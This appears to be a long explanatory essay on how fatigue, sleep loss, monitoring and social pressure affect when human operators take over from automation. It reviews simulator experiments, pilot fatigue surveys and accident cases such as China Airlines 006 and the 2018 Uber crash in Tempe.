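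In each session, Bogg and Birrell removed the amber alert from one long stop. People intervened more often without the alert, both when the vehicle was meant to seem stuck and when it needed no help, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help. Because right and wrong interventions rose together, this looks more like a lower criterion (more readiness to intervene) than better sensitivity (more skill at telling which vehicles need help), in signal detection terms.

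The longer a vehicle stood still, the higher the rate of intervention (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the unneeded interventions came while a vehicle was picking up or dropping off passengers. These stops were long, and the people monitoring the vehicles could not see whether anyone was getting in or out. One participant said that as time passed without news, they started to doubt that the stop was deliberate.

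Bogg and Birrell attribute the interventions to people's desire to resolve the tension of an unfinished event and their preference for doing something over waiting (*action bias*). They did not test either explanation, and there is a simpler one. Participants had learned that amber meant a stop that was probably temporary, so the "alert" partly reassured them. They had also learned that green meant the vehicle was moving, so if the border stayed green after the vehicle had stood still for half a minute, they had good reason to suspect a fault.

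The stop without an alert was always the last one for that vehicle, so people may have intervened more because they had grown tired, impatient or more practised. The result is also uncertain because each person saw only two such stops of each kind. The vehicles' messages affected people's decisions much more than the border did. People intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help and 6% of the time when it did not.

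If operators do feel an urge to act, a designer can weaken it by showing them that the automation has detected the situation and is still working. For example, a message that passengers are boarding would give the operator a reason to wait. Such messages are dangerous when the automation is wrong, because they also discourage needed interventions.

### Passengers, colleagues and employers

Passengers can lead a driver to stop using automation that the driver trusts. One of Nordhoff's interviewees reported that his wife had threatened to divorce him if he used Full Self-Driving Beta with her in the car again. Another was less willing to use it with his family aboard because a sudden correction might upset them. Nordhoff suggests that drivers may respond by using and testing such systems when alone.

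A driver who gives in to her passengers is not necessarily making an intent error, because their discomfort is a real cost of leaving the automation on. Let *c* be that cost as a fraction of the harm of an accident, and suppose that they are comfortable when she drives by hand. She should then disengage when

*p* > (*m*₀ − *c*) / (*a* − *m*₁ + *m*₀)

If the discomfort is a thousandth as bad as an accident, the rested driver's threshold falls from 0.2% to zero, so she should drive manually. The tired driver's threshold falls only from 1.1% to about 0.8%, so at a 0.5% chance of failure he should still leave the automation on and put up with the complaints.

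Drivers also feel pressure from strangers. One interviewee switched the system off whenever somebody followed closely, for fear of an accident or an angry driver behind. Another switched it off when he or she saw a woman with a dog at a corner, in case the car made a stupid turn in front of her. The driver gets the blame for how the car behaves. But disengaging to avoid embarrassment may add more risk than it is worth, particularly if the driver is tired or out of practice.

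Sharing work with colleagues can affect an operator's decision. In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, participants intervened by assigning the vehicle to an imaginary second operator, so a false alarm made no extra work for anyone. In a real control room, a monitor who calls a busy colleague for nothing will get complaints, and may wait longer next time. Sharing work can also make people try less hard. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment in which people in groups of nine thought of fewer uses for a knife than people working alone, because their own effort seemed dispensable. The difference disappeared when the object was a detached doorknob, which was harder to think of uses for. Dzindolet and colleagues expect an operator to reduce her effort in the same way when she believes the machine is better than she is.

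Employers can influence the choice through what they reward and punish, though neither Nordhoff's interviews nor the remote-monitoring experiment measured this. A manager who blames operators for every missed disengagement, but never learns of the unneeded ones, gives them a reason to disengage too soon. If the manager counts every intervention as lost time, they have a reason to wait. Operators may therefore judge the automation correctly and still choose what is safer for their jobs.

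## How lack of sleep changes the decision

A common argument goes further than Dzindolet and colleagues' expectation that tired operators will use automation more, and predicts missed disengagements:

1. Operators who have lost sleep save effort.
2. Operators who save effort check the automation less.
3. Operators who check the automation less notice its failures late or not at all.
4. Therefore, operators who have lost sleep disengage failing automation too late.

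In one of the few experiments that test the argument directly, sleepy people checked an automated aid more than rested people did and were less likely to follow its bad advice. This is evidence against the argument, even though each of its premises sounds plausible.

### A night in a simulated plant

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) asked 32 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support plant that automatically kept its oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within limits. When something broke, an alarm came on, and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Each repair took 60 seconds, during which the student controlled the affected subsystem by hand. As side tasks, students also recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked an icon that appeared about twice a minute to confirm a communication link.

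Half the students had an aid that only diagnosed the fault, and the other half had one that also carried out all the necessary steps once the student confirmed its diagnosis. Students could check any diagnosis against tank levels, flow readings and history graphs. Each of these stayed hidden until the student clicked on it and then appeared for ten seconds, so the experimenters could record exactly what each student had looked at.

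Every student worked one day session, from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., and one night session, from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. In each session, they worked without the aid for 40 minutes, with it for two hours, and without it for the last 40 minutes. The experimenters told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid was right every time until near the end of the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Sixteen students received the wrong diagnosis during the day and the other 16 at night.

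| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Relevant readings checked before ordering a repair | 92% | 97% |
| Time from the alarm to the first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The third premise holds, at least for rested people. The seven who followed the wrong diagnosis during the day had been checking an average of 75.5% of the relevant readings, and fewer as the session went on, while the nine who caught it had been checking 94.9%. On the wrong diagnosis itself, the seven checked 61.5% of the readings they needed, and the nine checked all of them.

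The first two premises have much weaker support. Students rated their effort higher at night than by day and spent some of that effort on extra checking.

The extra effort hurt performance on one of the two side jobs. At night, students took longer and longer to click the communication icon, even while they had the aid, though their carbon dioxide records held up. After the experimenters took the aid away, students who had used the more automated aid also took longer to deal with faults at night than by day, while those who had used the simpler aid had no more trouble at night than by day. The statistical evidence for this difference is borderline, so this finding is less certain than the increase in checking.

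The sleepy students were good at catching a bad aid but worse at managing without it. If the difference is real, it matters for the threshold at which an operator should disengage, because sleep loss would add to the return-to-manual decrement and make taking over riskier, particularly for people whose automation had been doing most of the work.

### Which goals a tired person protects

Reichenbach and colleagues explain their results with the compensatory control model, which G. R. J. Hockey proposed in 1997. According to the model, people under stress or fatigue protect the goals they consider most important, by working harder or by letting less important goals slip. Earlier experiments had found this pattern in operators who had gone a night without sleep. They managed faults about as well as usual, but reported more effort and neglected side tasks.

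The model fits the plant experiment well, but it would also have fitted the opposite result, because tired students should keep checking the aid if they regard checking as part of the main job and stop if they regard it as a chore. Reichenbach and colleagues acknowledged that they could not derive a clear prediction before the experiment. If anything, sleepy operators in the earlier experiments had gathered information in less demanding ways, which suggested that they would check less. The explicit instruction to check in the plant experiment may have led students to treat checking as part of the main job, and so to keep doing it.

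The first premise should therefore say that operators who have lost sleep save effort on whatever they consider less important. A ship's officer is likely to skip the hourly position check at four in the morning if they think of it as paperwork, but may still do it if they think of it as navigation.

Reichenbach and colleagues offer two further explanations for the extra checking. The students may have been less willing to take risks, as other research had found in people who had gone up to 36 hours without sleep. Checking also gave them something to do, which may have helped them stay awake during a session of mostly routine monitoring, which itself causes passive fatigue. If that was the reason, a busier operator might not do the extra checking.

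Some evidence also supports the original premise. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* studied people who had slept too little, rather than not at all. It cautiously interprets their choices as a sign that they relied on low-effort strategies, favored immediate rewards and put less effort into combining feedback over time. But many operators work after several short nights, which is a different kind of sleep loss from the students' single long period without sleep.

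### How much to make of seven against one

The difference between 7 of 16 and 1 of 16 is large, but the groups are small. If day and night made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. If two more students had followed the wrong diagnosis at night, that figure would have been about 25%.

The two groups also differed in when they first used the aid. Those who experienced the failure by day had first used it at night, a week earlier, and the others had first used it by day. Habits formed in the first session might explain part of the difference. The longer checking times at night could simply reflect that sleepy people do most things a little more slowly, but slowness does not explain why they looked at more readings.

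The students were not very impaired. On a simple reaction test before each session, they took 309 milliseconds at night and 293 by day, about 5% longer at night. They were young, knew they were in an experiment and had to stay careful for only four hours. A night-shift operator has to stay careful all week, with an aid that she may never have seen fail. The students also had time to spend 20 seconds checking before they acted, and the experiment does not show what they would have done with only five.

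Finally, each student saw the aid fail only once, so the experiment tested whether sleepy people catch a first failure but could not test whether they change their behaviour after several failures.

### When the rules change without notice

Sleepy people seem to be bad at changing their behaviour after repeated errors. In *Feedback Blunting* (2015), researchers at Washington State University kept 13 people awake for 62 hours while 13 others slept normally. Participants saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each. They had to work out which numbers were worth responding to from the pretend money they won or lost. Partway through, the researchers reversed which numbers were worth responding to without telling anyone.

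In *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, the university's own account, Ferguson reports that rested participants caught on within 8 to 16 numbers, while sleep-deprived participants had almost no success even after 40.

The sleep-deprived participants had lapses of attention, as expected, but these did not account for their failure to adapt. Their scores on a test of working memory hardly changed. But when they received feedback on their choices, their skin conductance, a rough measure of emotional response, rose less than it did in rested people. The researchers call this feedback blunting, and suggest that a sleep-deprived person may register an error without it having much effect on the next choice.

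Later research mostly agrees. *Sleep Deprivation Diminishes Attentional Control Effectiveness and Impairs Flexible Adaptation* (Whitney, Hinson and colleagues, 2017) found that sleep-deprived people could keep information in mind and still adapt poorly when conditions changed. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* proposes that this happens because sleep loss weakens the link people form in memory between a choice and its outcome. People with amnesia have similar trouble learning from outcomes, though their logical reasoning stays largely intact.

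There is less agreement about the role of attention. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* also reports that people made poorer use of negative feedback, and it found this after as little as 8 hours of deprivation. But it suggests that loss of alertness may be part of the reason.

An operator deciding whether to disengage has to learn from feedback too. Take the tired operator from the earlier example, who should disengage when the chance of failure exceeds 1.1%. He starts by thinking that it is 0.2%. He then sees three independent signs of trouble, each five times as likely if the automation is failing. The chance of failure is now about 20%, and he should take over at once. But if each sign moves him only as much as one that is 1.5 times as likely under failure, he will put the chance at 0.7% and leave the automation on. He has seen every sign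 and is still too late. (The numbers are again illustrative, and nobody in these experiments measured how much weight people gave to each sign.)

This result and the one from the plant can both hold, although they look like opposites. The students had learned what each fault looked like and knew the aid could be wrong, and a full check of the readings on their screens would expose a wrong diagnosis whatever had happened before. The Washington State participants could discover the reversal only from the results of their own choices. A sleepy operator may therefore be able to carry out a check she has learned, yet be slow to realise that the situation has changed in a way her usual checks do not cover.

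The results of the two experiments may differ for simpler reasons. The Washington State participants had been awake for up to 62 hours and had less than a second to respond, while the students had been awake for a little over 20 hours and could take as long as they liked, within reason. Neither experiment varied these conditions, so the difference between checking and updating is a plausible explanation that still needs a test. One way to test it would be to have the sleepy students continue the plant task while the aid keeps failing. If the explanation is right, they should catch the individual errors but be slow to stop relying on the aid.

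Written checks may be more useful at night. A tired pilot can follow a rule such as "if the two altimeters differ by more than 200 feet, disconnect" by comparing two numbers. If the rule is "disconnect if you lose confidence in the autopilot," she has to notice that her confidence is falling, and sleep loss may prevent that.

### Woken to take over

Automated cars may one day let drivers sleep. A sleeping driver cannot decide when to disengage the automation, so the system has to start the handover, and the driver has to take control moments after waking. The driver is then likely to have *sleep inertia*, the grogginess and slow thinking that follow waking and can affect even people who have slept enough.

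*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 drivers in a simulator. They came in the evening, having slept about four hours the night before. Once the automation was on, the seat reclined and they had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep. The seat then came upright, an alarm sounded, and a voice told them that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. Drivers took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel, and the car stopped if they did not press it in time. They took over on a straight rural road with no traffic, then drove through a town for five to ten minutes. For comparison, each driver also took over once after staying awake listening to a podcast.

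How long drivers had been allowed to sleep made little difference to how they drove afterwards, but the stage of sleep from which they woke mattered more. They took longer to take over mainly when they woke from the lightest stage. After the two deeper stages, takeover times showed only a weak tendency to rise, but drivers made more errors once they were driving. Pressing the button quickly therefore did not prove that a driver was ready to drive, and a designer who tests a 30-second warning only by counting successful takeovers would miss these errors.

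After deeper sleep, the drivers' brain activity still contained many of the slow waves typical of sleep, but their hearts beat faster than when they had stayed awake. Tomzig and colleagues suggest that the fast heart rate came from the stress of acting while groggy. They recommend that systems avoid waking people from deeper sleep or, if that isn't possible, give them time to recover before handing over control.

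The results have some limits. The researchers could not choose the sleep stage from which each driver woke, so drivers who slept deeply may have differed in other ways, such as being more tired to begin with. All the drivers had slept too little the night before, so the study cannot separate the effects of sleep inertia from those of a short night. The drivers also took over on an empty, straight road, which is about as easy as a takeover gets.

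Taking over from the automation is riskier for a while after the driver wakes. If the automation can keep going for another ten minutes, it is usually better to wake the driver and wait before handing over control. If it can't, stopping may be safer than handing control to someone who was asleep half a minute ago, depending on where the car would stop.

Tomzig and colleagues report a recommendation that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. They also describe a 2011 Air Canada flight on which the first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking. The incident that followed injured seven passengers, and investigators blamed it mainly on sleep inertia.

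### What investigators knew about China Airlines flight 006

Near the end of a long flight in 1985, a China Airlines captain disengaged his autopilot too late. Investigators were cautious about attributing the delay to fatigue, although the case appears to fit the common argument that fatigue makes operators slower to disengage automation.

The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), based partly on the aircraft's flight data recorder, documents the delay.

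| Time after the outer right engine failed to respond | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 32 s | The engine flames out, and the aircraft starts to lose speed |
| 2 min 33 s | The autopilot has turned the control wheel as far left as it can |
| 2 min 48 s | The wings, until now tilted slightly left, pass through level |
| 3 min 23 s | The aircraft is banked 23° to the right |
| 3 min 40 s | The captain disengages the autopilot, with the aircraft banked 64° |

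The autopilot could not use the rudder, which is the proper remedy for uneven thrust. The captain's training manual advised pilots in this situation to trim the rudder, disengage the autopilot, retrim by hand and then re-engage it. The captain knew he was in this situation, because he was discussing the engine with his flight engineer, but he left the autopilot on while he concentrated on the falling airspeed. The instrument showing the roll was right next to the airspeed indicator, but he did not notice what it showed until he disconnected the autopilot.

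It was 2:14 a.m. in Taipei, four to five hours after the captain's usual bedtime, and the flight had been in the air for nearly ten hours. He had been off duty for five of those hours and had slept for about two, in a bunk behind the cockpit. He had then been back at the controls for two or three hours (the investigators' report gives both figures). Before the flight he had been off duty for more than 15 hours. The report's sleep history covers the nights of 14 to 17 February but not the night before he flew.

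The NTSB said that monotony, boredom and fatigue could have impaired the captain, but that his performance did not show that they had. It noted that he had slept during the flight and was alert to the engine problem as it developed, and that the first officer, who had rested for less time, had warned him of both the falling speed and the bank. It attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause.

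That reasoning is not entirely convincing. A captain who watches one instrument closely and ignores the one beside it is alert in a sense, but the compensatory control model predicts this kind of narrowing in a tired person. The two hours in the bunk are also weak evidence that the captain was rested. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours and then had three hours in bed. Their reaction times recovered, but they still responded more often than usual when they should have held back. These errors returned to normal after eight hours in bed the following night. The captain had been awake for far less than 40 hours, so the comparison is loose, but the study is a reason not to assume that a short sleep fully restores a person's decision-making.

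Code7700's *Case Study China Airlines 006* calls it hard to believe that experienced pilots could fail so completely without fatigue, and doubts the NTSB's decision to leave fatigue out of the causes. This is also an inference, based on how badly things went, and rested people can fixate on a problem and forget to look elsewhere too. The investigators had little evidence that could have settled whether fatigue played a part. The cockpit recorder kept only the last 30 minutes of sound and had recorded over the upset by the time the crew stopped it, and nobody gave the pilots medical tests after landing.

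The NTSB gave a reason for the delay that resembles the second premise. With the autopilot on, the captain only had to monitor the flying, while disengaging it would have meant harder and more absorbing work during an engine problem. A wide-awake captain could have made the same choice for the same reason. The accident is therefore weak evidence about sleep, though it is good evidence that automation can hide a growing problem from a distracted pilot.

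### Leaving pilots to judge their own fatigue

Airlines and regulators limit working hours, but they also rely on pilots to stand down when they are too tired. The FAA says in Fox News' *Hidden danger in cockpit surfaces* that US pilots who feel fatigued or unfit must report it, and that the airline must then remove them from duty. Only the pilot can observe the condition that triggers this rule, and that condition may impair the pilot's judgment.

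Such a rule can fail because pilots misjudge how tired they are. Whitney and colleagues note that fatigued people often underestimate how much sleep loss affects their decisions. The rule can also fail because pilots know they are unfit and fly anyway, and figures are now available on how many say they do.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, commissioned a survey from the consultancy Baines Simmons and published it in late October 2026. According to AVweb (2026), about 7,200 pilots in 32 countries answered between early August and early September. Of these, 37.2% said they report it when they are too fatigued or unfit to fly, while 24.2% said they fly anyway without reporting it. Another 16.8% call in sick, according to iefimerida's *Έρευνα*, a Greek news report on the survey. On these figures, 54% stay off the flight, but the airlines learn the real reason from only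 about two-thirds of them.

The pilots' reasons have more to do with their employers than with failing to notice that they are tired. Only 11.9% said they trusted their airline's system for reporting fatigue, and 69.1% worried about the consequences of refusing to extend a duty period. The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* reports that 40% of the pilots at Spanish airlines regularly fly fatigued, compared with 10% at British ones. Differences in how well pilots notice their own tiredness are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

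The percentages need some care. The Straits Times' *3 in 4 pilots report dozing off or fighting sleep* mentions that the survey was voluntary and online, so exhausted and angry pilots may have been more likely to answer. The association that paid for it campaigns for stronger protection against fatigue. The head of Baines Simmons said that the results record pilots' experiences and do not directly assess flight safety. The 24.2% is a share of pilots describing what they usually do, so it does not mean that unfit pilots fly a quarter of all flights.

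The most quoted result, that 76.8% of respondents had at least one "microsleep" at work in the previous four weeks, may also sound worse than it is, because pilots mentioned head nodding and fighting to keep their eyes open as well as brief, uncontrolled sleep, according to The Straits Times. ETSC's *Survey raises concerns over commercial pilot fatigue in Europe* (2023) reports almost the same figures from the 2023 survey for the same association, 75% for microsleeps and 12% for trust in reporting. This suggests that the answers are stable, though the same bias in who responds could have affected both surveys.

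Official records can't easily correct for such biases, because a pilot who hides her fatigue and lands safely leaves no record of it. In a 2026 study, the European regulator EASA found that fatigue was among the most consistent precursors of safety problems, but it acknowledged important limits in the incident reports it used (ETF, *EASA report highlights fatigue and communication issues*).

A formal fitness check may reveal little about a pilot's fatigue. The Spokesman-Review's *A plane was flying with 159 onboard when both pilots fell asleep* summarises the investigators' preliminary report on a Batik Air flight from Sulawesi to Jakarta on 25 January 2024. Both pilots had passed their health checks. About half an hour after take-off, the captain asked the second pilot for permission to rest, and slept for just under an hour. When he woke, he offered the second pilot a turn. The second pilot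 declined, so the captain went back to sleep.

The second pilot then spoke to air traffic control in Jakarta and fell asleep too. Controllers called repeatedly and asked other aircraft to try, but nobody answered. The captain woke 28 minutes after the second pilot's last transmission, saw that the aircraft was off course and corrected it. They landed safely, but during those 28 minutes nobody on board could have disengaged the automation if it had malfunctioned.

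The second pilot had one-month-old twins, was sleeping badly and had moved house the day before. He may have misjudged how tired he was when he turned down the rest, or been reluctant to sleep in front of his captain. European rules allow short rests of this kind to manage unexpected fatigue, while US rules forbid sleeping in the cockpit, according to The Independent. Where pilots may take turns napping, a nap is safe only if the other pilot can stay awake, and that pilot, though tired, is usually the person best able to judge this.

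Regulators can choose a trigger that other people can observe, such as time off duty. US rules, for example, require at least ten hours of rest before a flight duty period, with the opportunity for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. An airline can verify that a pilot had this time off, but not how much the pilot slept.

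## How long hours of monitoring change the decision

A pilot who has had ten hours of rest before a flight can still tire at work, because monitoring can tire a rested person within half an hour. Researchers study this in two ways. The vigilance decrement is a decline in performance in which people watching for rare signals detect fewer of them, or respond more slowly, as time goes on. Passive fatigue is a state that researchers usually measure by asking people about their energy, interest and concentration. The two often occur together, but a person can feel dull and still detect every signal.

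Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2010) write in *Simulator Methodologies for Investigating Fatigue and Stress in the Automated Vehicle* that even a short monotonous drive can increase fatigue and stress. They call for countermeasures for drivers who are awake but no longer involved in the driving.

### Forty minutes of watching for failures

In one experiment, 60 students sat for 40 minutes in a simulated car that steered itself and kept its own speed through fog. Other cars waited at junctions, and about one in 19 stuck out about 40 centimetres into the student's lane. The automation could not detect the cars that stuck out, so the students had to press a button when they saw one. Each waiting car was visible for only a third of a second.

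Students detected fewer dangerous cars in the second ten minutes than in the first, and then their detection rate levelled off. False alarms also fell. When both fall together, people have usually raised their criterion, meaning they require more evidence before responding. Dangerous cars were rarer in the real drive than in the practice drive, where they made up one car in ten, so the students should have required about twice as much evidence before pressing the button. Part of the decline in detection may therefore reflect sensible learning instead of failing attention.

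A driver may be right to accept missing more failures to make fewer needless takeovers, if failures are as rare as she has come to believe.

### Depleted attention or too little to do

Researchers disagree about why vigilance declines. According to the resource theory, watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up attention faster than the brain can restore it. If so, vigilance should decline faster when monitoring is harder, and the remedy is to make the task easier. According to the underload explanation, people with too little to do get bored and put in less effort. In that case, vigilance should decline most when monitoring is easy, and the remedy is to give people more to do.

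The foggy drive gives the resource theory some support. Students detected more dangerous cars when the cars came every four seconds instead of every two, and when the cars alternated predictably between left and right. The students also reported high workload and stress. But people usually do worse on harder tasks whether or not their attention declines over time, and detections did not fall reliably faster in the harder versions. The drive was also unusually busy, with 15 to 30 cars a minute to judge, while a driver on an empty motorway may have nothing to judge for an hour.

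Other evidence favours underload as the explanation. In *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, Saxby, Matthews and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study in which fatigued drivers steered worse on straight roads but not on bends, which took more work. In their own experiment, 168 students spent 10 or 30 minutes in one of three conditions. Some steered against gusts of wind, which causes active fatigue, some drove normally, and some watched a fully automated car for a failure signal that never came. Everyone then drove manually on a straight road, and after about two and a half minutes a parked van pulled out in front of them.

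Drivers who had been watching the automation took 1.38 seconds to brake, compared with 1.22 for those who had driven normally and 1.16 for those who had steered against the wind. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels over four metres in the 0.16 seconds between the first two groups. Most drivers hit the van, including all 28 who had watched the automation for half an hour. But the drivers who had watched the automation stayed steadier in their lane than those who had steered against the wind, so anyone judging them by their steering would have thought them fit to drive.

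Saxby and colleagues consider the underload explanation tentative. They did not vary the workload during the final stretch, and drivers in the automated car reported trying as hard to concentrate as those who had driven normally, so the automated-car drivers had not simply given up.

Whether fatigue caused the slow braking is also uncertain. *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023) reports a similar experiment with 180 drivers, in which automation again slowed emergency braking but did not make drivers feel more fatigued. Drivers who reported more confusion braked faster. How tired a driver feels therefore seems a poor guide to how quickly she will react after taking over.

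Whatever the cause, slow braking after a takeover affects the decision to disengage. The van had nothing to do with the automation, so the delay adds to *m*₀, the risk of taking over from automation that is working. After half an hour of monitoring, a rested driver may therefore have a higher threshold for disengaging than when she set off, and may be less likely to notice the signs that she has reached it.

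### Drivers who choose when to use automation

In *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2012) tested whether drivers would stay more alert if they could switch the automation on only when they wanted a break. On a monotonous 35-minute drive, one group could choose to use full automation, and the other had to drive by hand throughout. In the last five minutes nobody had automation, and every driver faced an emergency.

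Being able to choose whether to use the automation did not relieve drivers' fatigue or stress. Drivers who were fatigued before they started were more likely to use it, but using it increased their distress, especially if they were generally prone to fatigue. In the emergency, the group with the choice was slower to start steering.

The slower steering is the strongest of these results because it comes from comparing the two groups the experimenters set up. Neubauer and colleagues suggest that the option to use automation may itself have been distracting. The increase in distress is harder to interpret because the people who chose automation already differed from those who did not, and they might have become more distressed anyway.

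The finding about who chose automation supports Dzindolet and colleagues' expectation that tired operators will use it more, and conflicts with the experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur. However, in the slides *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, Matthews compares 44 people who used the automation with 49 who did not, and reports that feeling engaged before the drive predicted greater use. That seems to be the opposite result, since engagement is roughly the reverse of fatigue. The slides may contain a mistake, and the published article is the better source for its own finding.

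The experiment supports the conclusion that drivers did not manage their fatigue well by switching automation on. It did not test whether they would have switched it off at the right moment, because the experimenters decided when to do that. Matthews's conclusion that designers should not trust drivers to manage automation is therefore broader than the experiment supports.

### Drone operators who stopped taking advice

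In an experiment with 131 students controlling four simulated drones, reliance on automation did not increase as the session went on, and it decreased on the harder of the two main tasks. If tired people save effort, their reliance should have increased.

The session lasted two hours. In the harder task, the automation marked the enemy tanks in a photograph, and students had 20 seconds to decide whether to authorise a strike. Enemy and friendly tanks looked very similar. In the easier task, students counted green diamonds among other shapes, and the automation again suggested an answer. The automation's advice was right 86.7% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

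Students became much less engaged over the two hours. With the less reliable advice, their accuracy on the tanks held steady for about 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. They could see the drones approaching the end of their routes, so they probably made a final effort. A pure resource theory has trouble explaining this recovery, because depleted attention should not return just because the task is nearly over.

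Students also followed the advice about the tanks less over time, whichever version they had. They followed it too often at the start and too rarely by the end, given how often it was right. There was no clear trend for the diamonds. Matthews shows similar neglect in a two-hour drone simulation and asks whether operators were reducing their workload.

Healthy distrust could explain some of this, since agreement fell most among students with the poor advice, who had the most reason to be sceptical. But they had already trained for about an hour with advice of the same quality, so they should have known a good deal about it before the session began. Healthy distrust does not explain why students came to rely too little on advice that was right almost seven times in eight, or why they left more images unprocessed after the first 45 minutes.

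Operators' attempts to reduce their workload explain those unprocessed images. They could also explain the rejected advice, if considering the automation's opinion felt like extra work beyond judging the tanks. But operators trying to do less work would have found it even easier to accept every recommendation.

A third possibility is that students sometimes guessed. The tank task had only two answers, so a guess would agree with the automation half the time. A student who always judges correctly agrees with the better automation 86.7% of the time. If she starts guessing on a third of the photographs, she will agree about 74% of the time, and her accuracy will fall to 83%. She would appear to distrust the automation, although she had only stopped looking carefully. The diamonds had eight possible answers, so guessing there should have reduced agreement even more. The lack of a clear trend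 suggests that students guessed mainly on the tanks, if they guessed at all.

All three could have contributed, and it would help to know how closely students looked at the images they got wrong. The cause matters to designers of the automation because operators who distrust the advice need evidence that it is good, while operators who have stopped looking need a break.

### Watching makes short sleepers sleepy

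Monitoring can also bring out sleepiness that a person would not notice while busy. Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, ran three simulator studies with 59 people in total. In random order, each person drove by hand for about 48 minutes and supervised a self-driving car, with hands on the wheel, for about as long. The researchers counted slow rolling eye movements, which are typical of people drifting towards sleep. After each drive, participants rated their sleepiness and took a five-minute reaction test.

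| Average when driving by hand / when supervising | First study | Repeat | With music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow eye movements | 5.0 / 14.5 | 0.8 / 6.9 | 0.8 / 5.8 |
| Sleepiness rating | 5.4 / 6.9 | 5.5 / 6.6 | 4.7 / 5.9 |
| Responses slower than half a second | 1.0 / 2.3 | 0.6 / 1.7 | 0.8 / 0.5 |

Supervising made people sleepier in all three studies. It also led to more very slow responses, except in the study where participants listened to their own music. Each study used different people, so the difference does not prove that music helped. The participants with music still felt sleepier and had more slow eye movements when supervising.

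Wrist monitors showed that the participants were not well rested, averaging about six hours' sleep a night over the previous two weeks. In the repeat study, those who usually slept less had more slow eye movements while supervising. The results therefore do not show that monitoring would make a rested person sleepy. As the title suggests, the participants were probably sleepy already, and driving by hand had masked it.

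A test driver who feels fine driving herself to work may be struggling to stay awake after half an hour of supervising, which makes it harder for her to judge her fitness before a shift. Driving by hand may keep her more alert, a benefit of disengaging that the threshold formula leaves out. But she may not recover immediately. In Saxby and colleagues' experiment, drivers were still slow to brake two and a half minutes after taking over.

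### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The times below come from the NTSB, except that of the alert, which comes from the newsletter article *Blind Spot*.

| Time before impact | Event |
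|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | The system detects the pedestrian |
| 1.2 s | The system determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| About 0.2 s | The system alerts the operator that it is slowing the car |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer |

The system first classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, and at other times as an unknown object or a bicyclist. *Blind Spot* reports that each time the classification changed, the system started tracking her afresh, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. By the time it determined that the car would hit her, it could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact and relied on the operator to act instead.

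The operator needed to disengage the system well before it alerted her. The car detected the pedestrian from a little over 100 metres away, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But she was streaming a television show on her phone and had been glancing down at it throughout the trip.

The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor and blamed the operator's distraction, which it called a typical effect of automation complacency. A distracted operator may be fully alert, whereas passive fatigue can slow an operator's reactions even when she is watching the road. Passive fatigue can lead to distraction, since a bored operator may reach for her phone. But this operator had put her phone near the bottom of the centre console at the start of the trip, so 19 minutes of monitoring cannot explain why it was there. Many earlier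 shifts without an accident might have made her complacent about looking down, which is different from being tired.

Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each test vehicle from two to one, while companies such as General Motors' Cruise used two, as Fortune (2019) reported. The NTSB accepted that a tablet Uber had installed made monitoring simpler, but found that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and took away a safeguard. A camera recorded the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed such recordings to check whether operators followed procedures.

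The Volvo's own collision warning, automatic braking and driver-alertness detection were off whenever Uber's system was driving. A series of decisions before the crash had therefore left one person's attention as almost the only protection against mistakes by Uber's system.

### Keeping test drivers alert

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test vehicles and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The NTSB said these changes began to address the lack of oversight, but this cautious praise does not show how well they worked.

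A second operator would cut missed hazards from one in ten to one in a hundred if each person missed one in ten and their misses were independent. But two people in the same car share the same dull road and may get tired together. Each may also watch less carefully because the other is there, as Dzindolet and colleagues' work on shared effort suggests. A second person can still help without watching perfectly, for example by telling a colleague to put her phone away.

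A camera that tracks the operator's gaze would probably have detected the problem in Tempe within minutes, if someone or something had acted on what it recorded. It is less suited to detecting passive fatigue, because an operator can keep her eyes on the road while her mind is elsewhere. Her steering may not show this either. Employers could add short reaction tests during breaks, but these would measure her alertness only at that moment.

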